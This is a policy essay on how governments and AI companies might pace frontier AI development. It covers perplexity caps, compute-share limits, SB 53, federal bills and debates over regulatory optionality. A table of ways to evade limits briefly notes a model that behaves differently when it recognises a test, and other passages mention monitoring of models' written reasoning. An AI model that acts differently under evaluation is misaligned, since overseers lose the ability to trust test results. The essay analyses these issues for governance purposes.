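Companies can also rewrite their triggers, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from its list of risks. Anthropic tightened its standards in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it then had, and had therefore delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months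 apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both assessments could be right, because delaying one company's training run doesn't stop its smaller experiments or its rivals' work.

Companies can therefore correct their own triggers very easily, which helps when a forecast fails. But a company under commercial pressure can also loosen a promise without a regulator's approval, as easily as Anthropic tightened one.

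### The debate over a limit on pretraining loss

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, agreed that some preparation was worthwhile. It also warned that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies, and that a political backlash might otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

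Two company leaders went further in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar call. OpenAI also published measurements of its own use of AI. Before June, its research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

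Pachocki then suggested something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most surprising new abilities come from models getting better at predicting text, so companies should track that directly. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p₁* to *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

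loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Better models have lower perplexity and loss.

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The limit would apply even if nobody had thought to test for the ability that appeared, so the proposal depends less than most on predicting the kind of danger correctly.

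Perplexity is hard to compare between models because it depends on how each one splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models each give a certain word a 1-in-64 chance. If one splits the word into two tokens, it gives each about a 1-in-8 chance and has a perplexity of 8. If the other splits it into three, it gives each about a 1-in-4 chance and has a perplexity of 4, so it looks much closer to the limit. Measuring per character would fix this example, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily build a shared test.

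Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, or change its training for ordinary reasons in ways that make its loss hard to interpret.

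Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concluded that a given loss sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. There is also a danger in pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

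A limit that misses part of the progress might still slow the rest. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models with downloadable weights that had the same perplexity over time. Their ability rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, two years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could cause, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

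Larsen and colleagues worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Rivals could then get the methods through theft or leaks, and a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because the time gained is useful and companies could amend the standard as flaws appeared. But Pachocki has not said who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit.

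In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company might publish the breakdown every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, and an auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen admit that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

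Amodei wants companies to wait before using their newest models for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model 14 days older than the newest has a time horizon only about 8 per cent shorter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would allow only models trained months earlier. After a six-month wait, a model's time horizon would be less than a third as long as the newest model's.

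| Limit | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | More reinforcement learning, or training that worsens the loss figure but not the model |
| Tests of the finished model | A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Labelling the research as something else, or using outside computers |
| Wait before using new models in research | Working with slightly older models |

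Several limits are harder for a company to get round than one, which is a good argument for Kaplan's use of more than one measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to new models, and to how well people can monitor those models, as to the usual performance measures.

None of these limits is law. Lifland also doubts that one country could slow down for long enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter. Lifland would pause AI research now and seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

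### Laws with a review built in

California's SB 53 requires safety plans, model reports and incident reports, making some of what companies had been doing voluntarily a legal duty. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general protections, which cover reports of broken laws.

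The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes. It cannot make those changes, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature amends it. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's computation threshold itself.

The definitions can go out of date between reviews. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that required five times California's compute threshold at one annual review would require less than the threshold by the next.

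Winter and Bullock give an example from SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model, about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments. If Newsom had signed the bill, the legislature would have needed to pass another to correct the threshold.

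Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have let an agency update the definition. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. The start-ups' worry was reasonable, and a definition that officials can easily change is also harder for a small company to plan around.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Winter and Bullock note that both laws demand much less detail than the EU's code of practice and mostly require documents that companies were already writing. This keeps the burden low and avoids having to predict which dangers will matter. But each company chooses its own triggers, so a weak plan can be legal.

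Even the EU's more flexible law has parts that officials cannot revise. The Commission can change which models count as posing systemic risk, but it cannot change the legislators' decision to apply the duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock say this already causes confusion, because it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one with its own duties.

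Neither state has much of an enforcement record. In the best-known test of SB 53, the Hugging Face hack, California decided that the law did not require a report. The Commission has been able to fine model developers for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether these laws change what companies do.

### Federal proposals that are not law

Under President Biden, the United States came close to a binding federal rule requiring companies building the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and no company objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The Biden administration had created the reporting scheme without a new act of Congress,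 so it could be started and ended quickly.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block individual models but would not set binding safety standards for all developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, by which time AI time horizons would be about 32 times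 longer if they grew at the rate METR estimates.

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people in control, and a managed pace for the whole industry. Amodei says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

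A decision by Congress to override state AI laws affects how soon anyone can correct a bad guess. In June 2025 members of Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although no federal rules existed to replace state laws. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a subtler version of this problem in a proposed federal framework. Congress could cancel state laws at once, but officials would need years to develop the tests, audits and definitions meant to replace them. The framework also relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and it left officials to work out the tests later with the companies they would be testing. The EU made a similar mistake by setting a date for its high-risk duties before the standards existed, but it could postpone the date.

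### The premises of radical optionality

In an April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock argue from four premises that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and build their ability to regulate well, so that they can respond to many possible futures.

One premise, which Winter and Bullock don't defend, is that somebody may develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In a shorter article that July, Bullock (2026) assumes only a small chance of this over the next 15 years or so. The recent forecasting record makes either version easier to accept than it was in 2016.

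However, they conclude from this premise that because so much is at stake, governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. That reasoning would justify nearly any harmless-looking measure, so it doesn't help a minister choose between two of them. Skilled people are often scarcer than money, as British officials found when Brexit planning took staff away from pandemic work.

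Winter and Bullock also assume deep uncertainty about what transformative AI will do and how to govern it. They point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. The first draft of the EU's AI Act is a closer example. Since 2016, though, AI has usually reached milestones earlier than forecasters expected, so a government that treats early and late arrival as equally likely will probably prepare too slowly.

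Winter and Bullock then argue that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which almost nobody would let private citizens buy freely. Supporters of leaving AI to the market could answer that it is more like the internet, which did well with little early regulation. Winter and Bullock reply that this view usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Their reply is persuasive only if their first premise is true.

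The last premise is that governments need years to build the ability to regulate, so they cannot wait for the technology to arrive. It is the best supported premise. European standards bodies missed two deadlines, and Britain could not create mass testing in a few weeks in 2020. Hiring is also hard, because AI companies sometimes pay many times what governments do. The UK's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

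Their list of things to build includes:

- mandatory reports to government and public safety plans, followed by independent audits
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law
- government testing of models, and help for companies to protect their models from theft
- higher pay and faster hiring for government AI experts
- definitions that an agency can update, and rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

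Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers rather than developers. If AI progress stalled, governments would have wasted money but not held back a useful technology. In terms of the regret table, this approach lowers the loss from writing rules late, because officials would know more and act faster, but it lacks the timely trigger that made the provisional rule the best option.

### Deciding when to use the powers

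Winter and Bullock want governments to restrict AI if it becomes clear that they need to, but don't say what would make it clear or who would decide. Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a national security priority.

McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of six American policy statements promising regular reviews had led to one. The air quality reviews did happen, partly because people could sue, though they were often late. British ministers had agreed to consider more radical ways of slowing a pandemic, but nobody drew up a plan. An agency with plenty of information but no deadline could easily put off a decision that would anger some of the richest companies in the world.

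Leaving the trigger open is defensible, because a legislature that had chosen one in 2024 would probably have used training computation or cost, and both would have become outdated. But legislators could require officials to make a decision without dictating what it should be. For example, a law could require the regulator to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days if an outside evaluator found that AI was doing most of a company's research. The regulator could decide to do nothing, and Congress could change the condition later.

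### The risk that agencies misuse them

Regulators might use new powers too early, or to punish companies for political reasons. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of these risks. They cite a dispute in which, by their account, the Department of War targeted Anthropic with powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime over lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They also note that a government might want the same powers, such as cutting a company out of defence supply chains, in a real emergency.

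They answer that collecting information, testing models and hiring experts give officials few opportunities for abuse, provided elected politicians supervise them. This is mostly convincing for the measures on the list, but less so for definitions that an agency can rewrite, because an agency that can extend a rule to a dangerous new model can also exempt a friendly company. One reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the President can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an independent expert staff.

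If officials without emergency powers learned from a mandatory report that a company was about to release a dangerous model, they would need a new law to stop the release, unless an existing one happened to apply. Congress passed only 27 laws in all of 2023. A narrow power to delay one model for a few weeks, with quick review by a court, would be open to much less abuse than general emergency powers, but Winter and Bullock don't propose one.

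### Whether the options will still exist

Waiting makes sense only if governments can still act later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they may not be able to. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a government would need in order to stop dangerous AI development. It would ban training above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research, and let other countries check that it was complying. The paper published in August 2026 then goes through the developments that could make this impossible. Some of them are:

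| Development | Could governments reverse it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | Smuggled chips may leave no formal records |
| Better methods cut the computation needed | Almost impossible | Nobody can withdraw a method that others know |
| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
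| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty | Restraint costs more as people use AI more |
| Rival countries refuse inspections | Yes | The United States and Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites |

Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running it, which explains much of the argument. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips for training, but only a few to run the finished model. The files for the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, but they could hardly search for every small computer that might run a copy.

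Better methods could eventually hide training as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall a thousandfold in between 20 months and a little over six years. That range is too wide for a government to plan around, and even the longest estimate is shorter than the ten years Winter and Bullock have in mind.

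Barnett also argues that nobody will see a clear point of no return. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and no one can predict what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, because clearer signs may come too late. If Barnett is right, a trigger may fail however carefully officials choose it, and acting late could cause far greater losses than any regret table that assumes recoverable harm would show.

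A weakness of this argument is that if nobody knows where the danger point is, nobody can say when precautions have gone far enough, so the same reasoning could support ever stricter limits. The plan also depends on a computation threshold, which Barnett accepts will need lowering as methods improve. Restricting research could slow those improvements, but it would mean monitoring scientists in several countries, perhaps including regular interviews about their work.

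Barnett's recommendations for the present are more modest. Governments would track AI chips, require location devices in new ones, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. Winter and Bullock also recommend reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. The main disagreement is over measures that burden developers now, such as limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards renting computing power online. A government following radical optionality strictly might reject that limit as a burden on companies, then find ten years later that it had given up the option it meant to preserve.
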